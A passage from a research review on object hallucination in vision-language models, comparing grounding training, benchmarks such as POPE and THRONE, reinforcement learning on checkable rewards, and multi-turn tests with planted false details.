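| Vicuna | Referring expressions | 61.89% | 3.41% | 12.85% | 28.76% |
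| Vicuna | Both | 73.66% | 3.64% | 12.60% | 26.06% |
| Llama-3 | None | – | 3.84% | 14.51% | 30.78% |
| Llama-3 | Referring expressions | 65.41% | 3.78% | 12.74% | 29.08% |
| Llama-3 | Both | 71.50% | 3.63% | 12.48% | 26.42% |
| Phi-3 | None | – | 3.28% | 12.99% | 27.18% |
| Phi-3 | Referring expressions | 67.09% | 3.43% | 13.30% | 27.75% |
| Phi-3 | Both | 73.33% | 3.68% | 12.27% | 27.74% |

Adding grounded captions raised Vicuna's score for drawing boxes around objects from 61.89% to 73.66%. Its captions of Objects365 images were no better than the base model's, however. Of the objects it mentioned, 12.60% were absent from the image, compared with 12.44% for the base model. Every grounded version scored within 1.5 points of the base model on FaithScore, which also covers colours, counts and relations.

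Llama-3 is a partial exception. With both kinds of grounding data, its share of absent objects on Objects365 fell by 14% in relative terms in both short and long captions, and the long captions became slightly longer. But its FaithScore for short captions got slightly worse. For a version of Vicuna with a different network between the image encoder and the language model, the share of absent objects in long captions rose by almost as much, from 31.5% to 35.1%. Because changes of this size occurred in both directions, the Llama-3 result is weak evidence that grounding helps.

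A study that used only POPE on MSCOCO would have found that training on both kinds of grounding data modestly helped Vicuna. Accuracy rose on all three sets of questions, and the average error rate fell from 15.8% to 14.4%, a relative reduction of about 9%. But the relative reduction in MSCOCO captions was 1%. On yes/no questions about the 285 Objects365 types that MSCOCO lacks, accuracy fell on the random and popular questions and rose only on the adversarial ones.

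Llama-3's POPE scores suggest that grounding changed how readily it answered "yes". On Objects365 questions about the 80 MSCOCO object types, grounding lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 75.5% with random absent objects, but raised it from 65.6% to 69.7% with adversarial ones. A general shift towards "no", the reverse of VCD's shift towards "yes", would produce this pattern. Geigle and colleagues don't report the share of "yes" answers, which would show whether this shift occurred.

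They conclude that there is no causal link between better grounding and less hallucination. They note that they trained on less data and for fewer steps than many other groups, so they can't rule out a benefit at a larger scale.

### Asking for boxes while the model writes

Training on bounding boxes might help only if the model also produces them when it answers, so Geigle and colleagues asked their grounded models to include a box for every object they mentioned. On Objects365, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell for all eight versions, by between 0.01 and 2.37 points. On MSCOCO, where there were fewer errors to remove, it rose for five.

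The captions also became less detailed. For Vicuna with both kinds of grounding data, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 12.60% to 11.54% on Objects365, while the average number of objects per caption fell from 1.79 to 1.52. That works out to about 5 fewer invented objects and 22 fewer real ones per 100 captions, a loss that someone who wanted a short, cautious description might accept.

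A model can also draw a box for an object that isn't there. When shown a painting with a vase, the same Vicuna model described "a woman with a vase" and drew a box for the woman, who was not in the picture. In another image, it drew an accurate box around a rhinoceros but called it an elephant.

The training data may explain the invented woman. Standard referring-expression datasets include only objects that are in the image, so the model learns to locate objects without practicing how to decide whether they are present. Once the caption contains "a woman", the most likely continuation is a plausible set of coordinates. The box then depends on the model's own earlier text, just as each word in the caption does.

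Recognising what is in an image and rejecting what isn't seem to be separate skills in newer models too. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions that always included "None of the above". Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 79% of the questions where another option was right, but only 32% of those where "None of the above" was right. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate model overall, answered 52% of the latter correctly. Cambrian-8B reached 65% on them, but got only 56% of all the questions right. Grounding data with no examples of absent objects trains only recognition.

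### Do yes/no scores predict free descriptions?

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that do well on POPE also describe images accurately. Eleven models each wrote detailed descriptions of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. Three language models then read each description without seeing the image and decided whether it implied that each of the dataset's 80 object types was present. Each language model answered three versions of the question, and a judgement counted only if all nine answers agreed.

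This procedure handles cases that CHAIR's word search gets wrong. When a model described a fruit display as inviting for shoppers, CHAIR counted "shoppers" as an invented person. Based on a human check of 165 descriptions, Kaul and colleagues estimate that about 4% of THRONE's judgements are wrong, compared with 9% of CHAIR's. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *SARGO* (2026).

The rank correlation between THRONE and POPE scores was 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The paper's abstract calls the two kinds of error "often anti-correlated", a stronger claim than this figure supports. With only eleven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive. Still, the result gives no reason to use a POPE ranking to predict how models rank on free description.

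Between versions 1.3 and 1.5 of LLaVA, the POPE F1 score rose from 73.0 to 86.1, but the share of described objects that were absent from the image, averaged over object types, also rose, from 20.1% to 30.1%. The precision and recall figures imply that the older version answered yes for about 71% of absent objects on POPE and the newer one for about 20%. Much of the POPE gain may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to answer yes, which has no counterpart in free description. The comparison is also between two different models rather than one model with and without a mitigation, so other changes could account for the worse descriptions.

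POPE's choice of questions adds to the problem. Half the questions concern objects that are present, but most of the 80 object types are missing from any one photograph. When Kaul and colleagues asked about every type in every image, the share of LLaVA-1.5's yes answers that were correct fell from 81.9% to 58.7%. This fuller version of POPE had a rank correlation of 0.4 with THRONE.

### A location task that did improve descriptions

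Kaul and colleagues also trained LLaVA on a looser form of grounding and got better results than Geigle and colleagues. They began each training example with a list of objects, each with a rough position such as "bottom left". The list also included six types of object marked "absent", usually ones that often appear alongside the objects in the image. When answering, the model could write such a list first or go straight to the description.

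| LLaVA-1.5 version | Described objects that were absent | Coverage | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.1% | 56.4% | 86.1 |
| Trained on lists, describes directly | 20.7% | 76.1% | 84.8 |
| Trained on lists, writes a list first | 13.9% | 77.0% | 86.7 |

Even without the list at answer time, invented objects fell by almost a third, and the descriptions covered far more of what was in the image. POPE scores got slightly worse. Free description can evidently improve a lot without any gain on yes/no questions, and a POPE gain can likewise fail to carry over to descriptions.

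It isn't clear how much of this comes from the locations. The lists also taught the model to name everything in the image, which neither of Geigle and colleagues' tasks requires, and Kaul and colleagues did not test lists without positions. They did test lists with and without absent objects on LLaVA-1.3, and found that practice in rejecting absent objects helped mainly when a question named the object. Including absent objects raised the POPE F1 from 78.0 to 82.8, but the share of described objects that were present rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%.

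The training may also have prepared the model for this test in particular. The lists came largely from MSCOCO annotations, and the THRONE score counts the 80 MSCOCO object types in other photographs from the same collection. A model that has learned to check for those 80 types will do well on THRONE but may do less well on a photograph of a workshop or a laboratory.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

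In every version that Geigle and colleagues tested, the share of absent objects in short captions was three to just over four times as high on Objects365 as on MSCOCO. For Vicuna's base model, the share was 3.68% on MSCOCO and 12.44% on Objects365. Most vision-language models are trained on MSCOCO photographs and captions, so tests on MSCOCO probably make them look more reliable than they are on a user's own pictures.

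Besides being less familiar, Objects365 labels more types of object than MSCOCO, which gives the scoring program more names to count as errors, and Geigle and colleagues had tuned their matching thresholds on MSCOCO. Their POPE results allow a closer comparison, because one set of Objects365 questions uses only the 80 MSCOCO types. On the adversarial questions, Vicuna's base model scored 81.4% with MSCOCO images and 70.8% with Objects365 images. On questions about the other 285 types, accuracy fell to 64.1%. So both new images and new kinds of object made the task harder, although the Objects365 scenes may also be more crowded.

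Kaul and colleagues found a similar drop in detailed descriptions. For the best of their eleven models, a version of LLaVA built on the language model Mistral, 15.6% of the objects described were not in the image on MSCOCO, compared with 42.2% on Objects365. The models' ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two collections, excluding one outlier. MSCOCO may therefore be adequate for ranking models but underestimate how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

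### Reinforcement learning on boxes

Since 2025, researchers have trained models to locate objects with the reinforcement learning methods they also use for maths problems. *Perception-R1* (2025) rewards each predicted box according to how much it overlaps the annotated one. The model gives several answers to the same question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If four boxes overlap the annotated one by 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.5, so the last two become more likely and the first becomes less likely. The reward doesn't depend on how the model describes an image, so any effect on descriptions has to be indirect, as in ordinary grounding training.

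In *PerPO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used overlap in a related way, for preference training. They had each model draw 20 boxes per question, ranked the boxes by overlap, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The table shows the effect on the models' boxes, on POPE, and on MMHal-Bench, where a language model grades answers to questions about images.

| Model | Correct boxes, RefCOCO | POPE | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench |
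|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% → 63.8% | 86.1 → 86.5 | 54% → 57% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 84.9% → 86.7% | 87.5 → 87.6 | 48% → 46% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 73.6% → 82.2% | 88.3 → 88.8 | 41% → 37% |

LLaVA-1.5 had the largest gain in localisation and was the only model that hallucinated more. Ordinary fine-tuning on boxes led to an even higher hallucination rate of 61%. LLaVA-OneVision improved on both localisation and hallucination, which is some evidence that a stronger model can benefit. But MMHal-Bench consists of specific questions and does not measure what a model adds unprompted to a long description.

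Zhu and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. As they added more, the boxes kept improving, but scores fell on LLaVA-Bench, the set of open-ended questions on which contrastive decoding also failed to beat greedy decoding. They settled on 3,000 examples. The drop counts against the hope that more box training alone would eventually produce the benefit that Geigle and colleagues failed to find. It doesn't show that hallucination increased, because LLaVA-Bench measures overall answer quality.

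### Locating errors in a description

*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the checkable reward but moved the task from the image to the text. GPT-4 changed one detail, such as an object, a colour or a number, in each of a set of human-written captions of about 200 words. The model sees the image and the altered caption, and earns the reward only if it copies out the wrong words. To do this reliably, it has to check the whole caption against the image. Unlike a referring expression, the altered phrase usually describes something that is not in the image.

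This training also reduced hallucination in free descriptions of MSCOCO images. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 5.1% to 4.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a relative cut of 12%, and from 4.8% to 3.9% in the 72-billion version, a relative cut of 19%. Wang and colleagues report neither the coverage nor the length of these descriptions, so the rates may have fallen because the models mentioned fewer objects.

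The results also cast doubt on whether better error-finding improved the descriptions. On a separate test of finding altered words, the skill the models were trained on, the small model's score rose from 21.9% to 35.6%, but the large model's rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%. The large model's descriptions nevertheless improved more, the opposite of what we would expect if better error-finding were the cause. Reinforcement learning may have changed something else, such as how cautiously the model writes, or the error-finding test may miss part of what the large model learned.

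Other recent methods reward the description directly. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) uses a reward that combines precision with coverage. In *VCap* (2026), a second model compares each caption with the image and a reference caption, and scores it for correctness, completeness and quality of writing. *Ground What You See* (2026) also rewards captions, but its comparison with and without that reward uses POPE, where the score rose from 86.6 to 88.7, and two sets of video questions rather than captions.

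There is clearer evidence that training on preferences between whole answers reduces hallucinations in descriptions than that training on bounding boxes does. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* reports that RLAIF-V, one method that trains on such preferences, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score on AMBER from 7.8% to 2.9% while coverage stayed almost the same.

Grounding can also help as a check while the model writes. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), a small verifier checks for visual evidence each time the model names an object. If the evidence is poor, the system goes back, blocks that word and its synonyms, and the model continues without them. This cut the CHAIR score on AMBER by 43.6% while keeping 99.6% of the coverage. On MSCOCO, it cut CHAIRi by 37% without shortening the captions. By contrast, when Geigle and colleagues asked for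 boxes, the model that had hallucinated the woman also gave her location, and the system had no way to reject either.

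## Training on maths and other checkable problems: the effect on factual and open-ended answers

Many models that reason step by step learned to do so on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in maths. This training greatly improves scores on visual maths, but in tests of open models it led to more errors on plain questions about images and left models answering unanswerable questions. Several newer methods try to fix this. The one with the most open-ended tests reduced hallucination in descriptions, but it trained on general questions about images rather than maths.

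### How a checkable reward works

The procedure is the one *Perception-R1* used for boxes, with a group of responses to each question scored against the group's average. For a maths problem, the score depends almost entirely on the final answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, use a typical version in which 90% of the reward is for the correct answer and 10% for following the required format. The most common algorithm, GRPO, turns each reward into an "advantage":

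advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training makes all of them more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a diagram marks two angles of a triangle as 50 and 60 degrees and the question asks for the third. The model gives eight responses, and two of them end in the correct answer, 70. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Three of the eight responses might look like this:

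| Reading of the diagram | Calculation | Final answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 60 (correct) | Correct | 70 | +1.73 |
| 40 and 70 (wrong) | Correct | 70 | +1.73 |
| 50 and 60 (correct) | Slip in the subtraction | 80 | −0.58 |

The second response hallucinated both angles, but their sum happens to be right, so training makes the misreading more likely. It also makes the correct reading in the third response less likely. Over thousands of problems, these accidents partly cancel out because a misread diagram usually leads to a wrong answer. They cancel out less when the model can often answer without the image, for example because the question repeats the numbers or one of the choices is the usual answer to that kind of problem.

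### Why the reward encourages guessing

This reward scores "I can't tell" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose the diagram is too blurred to read and the question offers four choices. The model declines in one of eight responses and guesses in the other seven, getting two right. The response that declined gets an advantage of −0.58, while the guesses average about +0.08. Training therefore makes guessing more likely, even though the model can't work out the answer from the diagram.

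Subtracting a point for wrong answers would change the incentive to guess. With +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right loses half a point on average, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested text models trained with ordinary reinforcement finetuning on three sets of unanswerable questions. Most declined less than 10% of the time, and some only about 1%. The researchers then repeated the training with unanswerable maths problems mixed in. When these made up 10% of the data, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable maths problems written by people, rose from 1% to 81%. Accuracy on answerable problems generally fell only a little.

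All the added problems were synthetic, yet refusal rates also rose on questions written by people and on SelfAware, which covers subjects other than maths. So guessing seems to come from what training rewards, and a small change to the training data can largely correct it. But in these tests, the right response is to decline the whole question. Someone who asks for the history of a local railway wants an answer that gives the facts the model can state reliably and leaves out the rest. A model could learn to refuse unanswerable questions and still fabricate a station's opening date in a long answer.

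### Different types of error in text models

Maths training could also affect different kinds of factual error differently. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 9,448 items that separates four types of failure in text models. Some items test for wrong or outdated knowledge. Others ask about things the model can't know, such as invented entities, private information or news from after its training. The reasoning items supply all the facts needed, and the instruction items set constraints on length, language or format. PRISM counts all four types of failure as hallucination. This report does not count a summary that is accurate but too long, so PRISM's scores for each type are more useful here than its overall scores.

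Wu and colleagues compared three ways of improving a model: more examples in the prompt, general instruction tuning, and fine-tuning on worked solutions to school maths problems. None gave stable improvements across the four types, and gains on some types came with losses on others. The maths training taught the model to copy worked solutions rather than rewarding it for its own correct answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

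Wu and colleagues also ranked 24 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had two of the three lowest average error rates, at 13.9% and 14.3%. Models that made fewer reasoning errors also tended to make fewer knowledge errors. There could still be a trade-off between reasoning and recall in training, because a larger or better-trained model can be stronger at both, while extra maths practice may improve a given model's reasoning and harm its recall.

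### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect more directly in vision-language models. It compares eight reasoning models with the original Qwen2.5-VL models that other groups had built them from. All the reasoning models, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, did worse than the originals on five sets of questions about images, including MMHal-Bench. Scores fell less for models trained only with reinforcement learning than for those first trained to imitate worked solutions.

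The researchers also assembled a test of 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, which ask about what is visible in the image. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Training | Tokens per perception answer | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1 | Reinforcement only | 90 | 62.3% | 51.8% |
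| ThinkLite-VL | Reinforcement only | 110 | 63.3% | 50.4% |
| MM-Eureka | Reinforcement only | 140 | 62.0% | 54.0% |
| MM-R1 | Reinforcement only | 140 | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| R1-OneVision | Imitation, then reinforcement | 163 | 55.7% | 44.2% |
| OpenVLThinker | Imitation, then reinforcement | 188 | 59.2% | 48.9% |

The two models with the longest answers had the lowest perception accuracy. They were also the only two whose training began with imitation, so the table can't show whether answer length or training lowered their accuracy.

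To test length separately, Liu, Xu and colleagues changed how long the same model reasoned. They limited its tokens, or added the word "Wait" to make it continue. In a third method, they took the average difference between the model's internal states in long and short responses and added a fraction of it while the model was writing. As reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell, and it peaked earlier on perception questions than on maths. Leaving the reasoning section empty also lowered accuracy on both. A product that always asks for long reasoning will therefore do worse on simple questions about a photograph, but switching reasoning off in a model trained to use it doesn't solve the problem. The third method has weaknesses, because the researchers derived it from responses to the test questions and it may have changed more than length.

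They also propose RH-AUC, a single score of how well a model balances reasoning and perception as the length of its reasoning changes. It is a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates. The smaller Ocean-R1-3B scores 0.53 and ThinkLite-VL-7B scores 0.52, although ThinkLite-VL is 10.5 points more accurate on perception and 4.8 points more accurate on reasoning. The calculation rescales accuracy to run from 0 to 1, which removes much of the information about how accurate each model is overall.

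Liu, Xu and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning models pay less attention to the image. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one. The reasoning models gave less weight to visual tokens and more to instruction tokens, and the weight on visual tokens fell further when the researchers lengthened the reasoning. This fits the report's earlier account of captions, in which the model's own text makes some words likely regardless of the image. But a low weight doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, because a few visual tokens may be enough.

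Liu, Chen and colleagues measured reliance on the image differently, by comparing the probability of a response given the real image with its probability given a blank one. Across four Qwen models and 5,000 training questions, 69.9% of responses were correct in the fifth that depended most on the image, compared with 52.9% in the fifth that depended on it least. But the measure predicted poorly whether a particular response was correct, scoring 0.585 where 0.5 is chance. Relying on the image is therefore linked to being right, but many errors must have other causes. The results were similar for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer reasoning model, and for the version that answers without long reasoning.

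Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, found the same drop in attention to the image as the first study, and looked at where in the reasoning errors occur. They used 700 questions about everyday scenes and 1,000 visual maths problems. Over 70% of errors came just after a point where the model was very uncertain about its next word, typically a word such as "however" or "therefore". Hallucination was three times as likely around these words as in ordinary description. Such words often introduce a new claim or a conclusion, so an earlier misreading may only become visible there.

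Qian and colleagues also found that when a model wrote that it was checking its work, its attention to the image did not recover. So a user who reads "let me look at the picture again" can't assume the model has taken any new evidence from the image.

It is unclear how far these effects extend to the strongest current models. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested only models built on Qwen2.5-VL. Outsiders can rarely make the same comparison for commercial models, because companies seldom release the version that preceded reasoning training.

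### Penalising answers that don't need the image

Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to correct the reward. In their method, EVAN, they determine what the model would answer without the important part of the image, and train it not to give that answer when the whole image is available.

They first used the comparison with a blank image to choose 7,774 of about 39,000 training questions, favouring those where the image mattered most. In each image, they blacked out the half of the patches that most influenced the correct answer. One question asks how long a train stops at Burlington. The timetable shows it arriving at 12:55 and leaving at 1:10, so the answer is 15 minutes. With those times mostly hidden, the model invented an arrival at 11:00 and a departure at 10:00, and answered one hour.

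Training then makes the model less likely to give such an answer when it sees the complete timetable. EVAN uses a wrong answer only if it is still fairly plausible given the full image and isn't longer than the model's normal responses. In one run, 17% of the candidates met both conditions. EVAN caps the penalty at the smallest advantage in the normal group, which stops these extra examples from dominating training.

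The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, mostly of visual maths.

| Model | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With EVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.7% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.3% | 56.5% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.5% | 71.9% | 73.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement over the original models comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and EVAN adds 1.1 to 1.4 points. For the smallest model, blacking out random patches gave 50.8%, so hiding the right part of the image rather than a random part accounts for about 0.8 points. The confidence intervals for EVAN and ordinary training don't overlap, but they come from sampling answers eight times from the same trained models, and a second training run might give a different gap.

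Better maths scores don't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations. Visual CounterFact is a more relevant test, because it alters the colour or size of familiar objects so that the right answer contradicts general knowledge. EVAN raised the smallest model's accuracy on this test from 81.6% to 85.0%, with almost all of the gain coming from questions about size. This suggests that the model had come to rely more on the image. Gains were smaller on general questions about photographs (54.5% to 55.8%) and on charts (81.7% to 82.6%).

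All of these tests have short answers. For the main comparison, Liu, Chen and colleagues left out free-form questions that would have needed a language model as grader, and they report no results for captions or conversations. The transfer tests compare EVAN with ordinary reinforcement learning but not with the original model, so they can't show whether EVAN recovers the perception accuracy that reasoning training seems to reduce.

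Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that better benchmark scores do not mean visual grounding is fully reliable in more diverse or open-ended settings, and that the reward captures only part of what makes reasoning good. It may not measure whether an answer is faithful to its evidence or whether the model's confidence is justified.

### Giving each word its own reward

Ordinary GRPO gives a misread angle the same credit as the correct calculation that follows it. *Hacking Hallucinations of MLLMs with Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with COPO, which adds a separate reward for each token. Half of this reward measures whether including the token makes a correct answer more likely, and the other half is meant to measure whether slightly altering the token makes the answer worse. In the paper's example, a caption describes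 a dog jumping for a frisbee "during sunset", although the photograph shows daylight. COPO gives "dog" a reward of 0.84 and "sunset" 0.06.

The formula for the second half doesn't match its description. As printed, it equals the reward that remains after the alteration, which would be highest for words that make no difference.

Unlike EVAN, COPO has results for free descriptions. Guo and colleagues asked four older models for detailed descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images.

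| Model | Descriptions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that were absent | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8% → 39.8% | 23.7% → 12.0% | 80.0 → 86.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8% → 24.8% | 9.9% → 8.3% | 58.5 → 78.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0% → 35.5% | 14.7% → 10.5% | 82.2 → 87.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.0% → 40.0% | 12.5% → 10.1% | 85.2 → 87.9 |

Hallucination fell in all four models. MiniGPT-4 gained by far the most on POPE, but the share of absent objects in its descriptions fell by only a relative 16%, the smallest reduction of the four. There are no coverage figures, but GPT-4o rated the descriptions as more detailed than those written without the token rewards, so it is less likely that hallucination fell simply because the models said less.

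It is harder to tell whether the token rewards caused the improvement. For comparison, Guo and colleagues report a version without them, which they describe as ordinary GRPO. Its hallucination figures (46.0%, 12.5% and 85.2) are identical to those of the untrained Qwen-VL. Either ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect on these figures, or the reported figures are the untrained model's. In the second case, some or all of the gain might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the token rewards.

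The visual maths tests used a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its score rose from 68.3% to 71.9% on MathVista and from 34.6% to 42.7% on We-Math, but fell slightly on MathVerse. Its score for drawing boxes on RefCOCO also rose, from 89.1% to 90.7%. Since no model has both maths and caption results, the study can't show that a gain on maths carries over to descriptions. Guo and colleagues list open-ended dialogue and multimodal retrieval among the settings they did not cover.

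### Training on the reasoning behind an answer

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, started with four models from the table of perception results that had already had reasoning training: R1-Onevision, MM-Eureka, ThinkLite-VL and OpenVLThinker. They first found that ordinary preference training mainly affects such models' final answers. Training on pairs with identical reasoning but different answers reduced hallucination about as much as training on pairs that differed in both.

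Most of the remaining hallucinations were in the reasoning. Errors there often carried over to the final answer, but when the reasoning mentioned no absent objects, neither did the answer. A grader that scores the reasoning along with the answer will therefore find more hallucinations than a user who reads only the answer.

Their method, RC-DPO, therefore compares the same good answer after two versions of the reasoning. To get the good version, they search through many candidates and have another model score them for accuracy and logic. To get the damaged version, they delete the 20% of words that paid most attention to the image. Training then increases this margin:

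margin = change in log p(answer after good reasoning) − change in log p(answer after damaged reasoning)

Here p is the model's probability of giving the answer, and each change is measured from the start of preference training. If p rises from 60% to 75% after good reasoning and falls from 50% to 40% after damaged reasoning, the margin is 0.22 − (−0.22), or about 0.45.

The model has the full image in both cases, so the margin can grow when the answer depends more on the model's own reasoning. This helps only if that reasoning is accurate. RC-DPO keeps ordinary preference training alongside the new objective and relies on it to make good reasoning more likely.

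The training used up to 15,000 examples from RLAIF-V, which is not a maths dataset. The next table gives relative reductions in error, calculated from Kong and colleagues' results. The POPE column averages the three question sets, and the caption column uses the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image.

| Model | POPE errors | Absent objects in captions | Hallucinated answers, MMHal-Bench |
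|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 40% | 18% | 16% |
| MM-Eureka | 12% | 28% | 25% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 10% | 35% | 36% |
| OpenVLThinker | 8% | 12% | 18% |

Hallucination fell on every test, and for three of the four models it fell more in open-ended answers than on POPE. But a larger gain on POPE did not reliably mean a larger gain on the other tests. R1-Onevision improved the most on POPE, but its improvement ranked third on captions and last on MMHal-Bench. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so each one changes the score by about a point, and the differences between models on it are less certain than the overall improvement.

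Part of the gain in descriptions may come from describing less. On AMBER, the share of MM-Eureka's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 21.2% to 16.2%, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.9%, and coverage dropped from 59.3% to 56.2%. The evidence of greater accuracy is stronger for R1-Onevision, whose share of absent objects fell from 6.6% to 4.4%, though its coverage also fell, from 63.7% to 59.5%. The training doesn't seem to have harmed maths, as MM-Eureka's accuracy on a set of MathVista questions went from 73.3% to 74.3%.

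Kong and colleagues also applied older mitigations to the same four reasoning models. RLAIF-V, which had cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination on AMBER by more than half, had little effect on them. The share of objects mentioned in captions that were absent from the image rose slightly in two models and fell slightly in the other two. The contrastive decoding methods VCD and SID raised average POPE accuracy in all four models, but they also raised the share of absent objects in all four models' captions.

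## Conversations with planted errors

When a vision-language model answers a question partway through a conversation, its input includes the earlier questions and answers as well as the image and the new question. If one of its earlier answers was wrong, it can make further errors based on that one, which researchers call snowballing. In the simulated conversations described earlier, Li and colleagues found that models hallucinated more when their own previous answers were included in the input.

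Single questions can't produce snowballing, so a mitigation can do well on them without being tested for it. Most tests of snowballing plant a false detail. Mitigations designed for single questions usually did little against planted errors, and in a few cases made things worse. One newer method, which uses a second model to look for false answers, does much better in shorter conversations.

Snowballing also occurs outside conversation. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that context, rather than length itself, causes the hallucinations in long answers. *Visual Multi-Agent System* describes the same problem among models that work together, where one model passes its error to the next as text.

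### Early tests with misleading dialogue

*Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning* (Park, Qian and colleagues, 2024) added an exchange before standard test questions. Some of the added questions were general, such as which colour dominates the image, and some were unrelated to the image. Others came from an automatic search for questions that fitted the image but led the model to answer the next question wrongly. The model under test wrote its own answers to all the added questions, so the researchers planted only the questions.

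General and irrelevant exchanges lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on three sets of questions by about 2% in relative terms, and adversarial ones by 13%. On one of the sets, the first adversarial exchange caused nearly all of the drop, with accuracy falling from 55.8% to 49.0% after one exchange and to 48.5% after four. Park and colleagues estimated how much the dialogue influenced each answer compared with the image. The dialogue's share was 37% when it had led the model into an error and 19% when it had not. Training on conversations with similar misleading exchanges reduced the 13% loss to about 5%, though some of the training examples came from the same question collections as the test.

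In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) planted the wrong answer in the conversation, as a false statement about an image that the model had apparently already made. They then asked a question that anyone could answer by looking at the image. On this test, called MMHalSnowball, the accuracy of open models fell by at least 31%. Their remedy, residual visual decoding (RVD), mixes the model's usual prediction with one based only on the image and the current question. According to the conference version, it removed more than 24% of the snowballed hallucinations.

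### Six turns around a false detail

Two turns are too few to show whether an error keeps growing. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore built 4,992 six-turn dialogues and set aside a random 2,000 for testing. A language model first breaks the description of a photograph into simple facts about objects, attributes and relations. The procedure then changes a fact by swapping an object for a similar one, altering a colour or number, or reversing a relation. In later questions, the user treats the changed version as true.

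In an invented example that follows the benchmark's design, a photograph shows a cat asleep on a green sofa, and the false detail is a dog. The user first asks which animal is on the sofa, then asks about a finer detail, such as the sofa's colour. At turn 3 the user asks why the dog is lying down, and the right response is that there is no dog. At turn 4 the user asks whether "it" has a collar, so the model must work out what the pronoun refers to. At turn 5 the user asks for a conclusion, perhaps what a dog on the furniture suggests about the owners. At turn 6 the user tells the model to look closely at the image again and name the animal. A model that accepted the dog at turn 3 might go on to describe its collar and then its easy-going owners, giving answers that are consistent with each other but false.

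GPT-5 grades every answer as right or wrong against a reference answer. Jiang and colleagues compared its grades with those of three human experts and found a correlation above 0.85. If they calculated this from grades for individual answers, split about evenly between right and wrong, GPT-5 and the experts would agree on roughly 92% of answers. According to the appendix, GPT-5 receives the image and the conversation, but the printed instructions are only to judge whether two texts have the same meaning. A grader that follows them could reject a true answer because it mentions a different detail from the reference.

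Two scores summarise each model's results. The visual fading ratio measures how much accuracy the model loses between the opening question and turn 5:

visual fading ratio = (accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 5) ÷ accuracy at turn 1

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.30% at turn 1 and 3.15% at turn 5, so its ratio is the 48.15-point drop divided by 51.30, or 93.86%. The snowballing resistance score is the share of dialogues in which the model answers all of turns 3, 4 and 5 correctly.

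### The collapse and the recovery

Jiang and colleagues tested eleven models. The table shows the accuracy of six of them at each turn, in percent.

| Turn | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5 | Seed-1.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic question | 61.35 | 51.30 | 61.65 | 67.95 | 65.60 | 65.05 |
| 2: finer detail | 31.60 | 26.95 | 34.00 | 38.95 | 37.80 | 37.45 |
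| 3: false premise | 1.70 | 32.75 | 51.45 | 46.70 | 69.25 | 61.25 |
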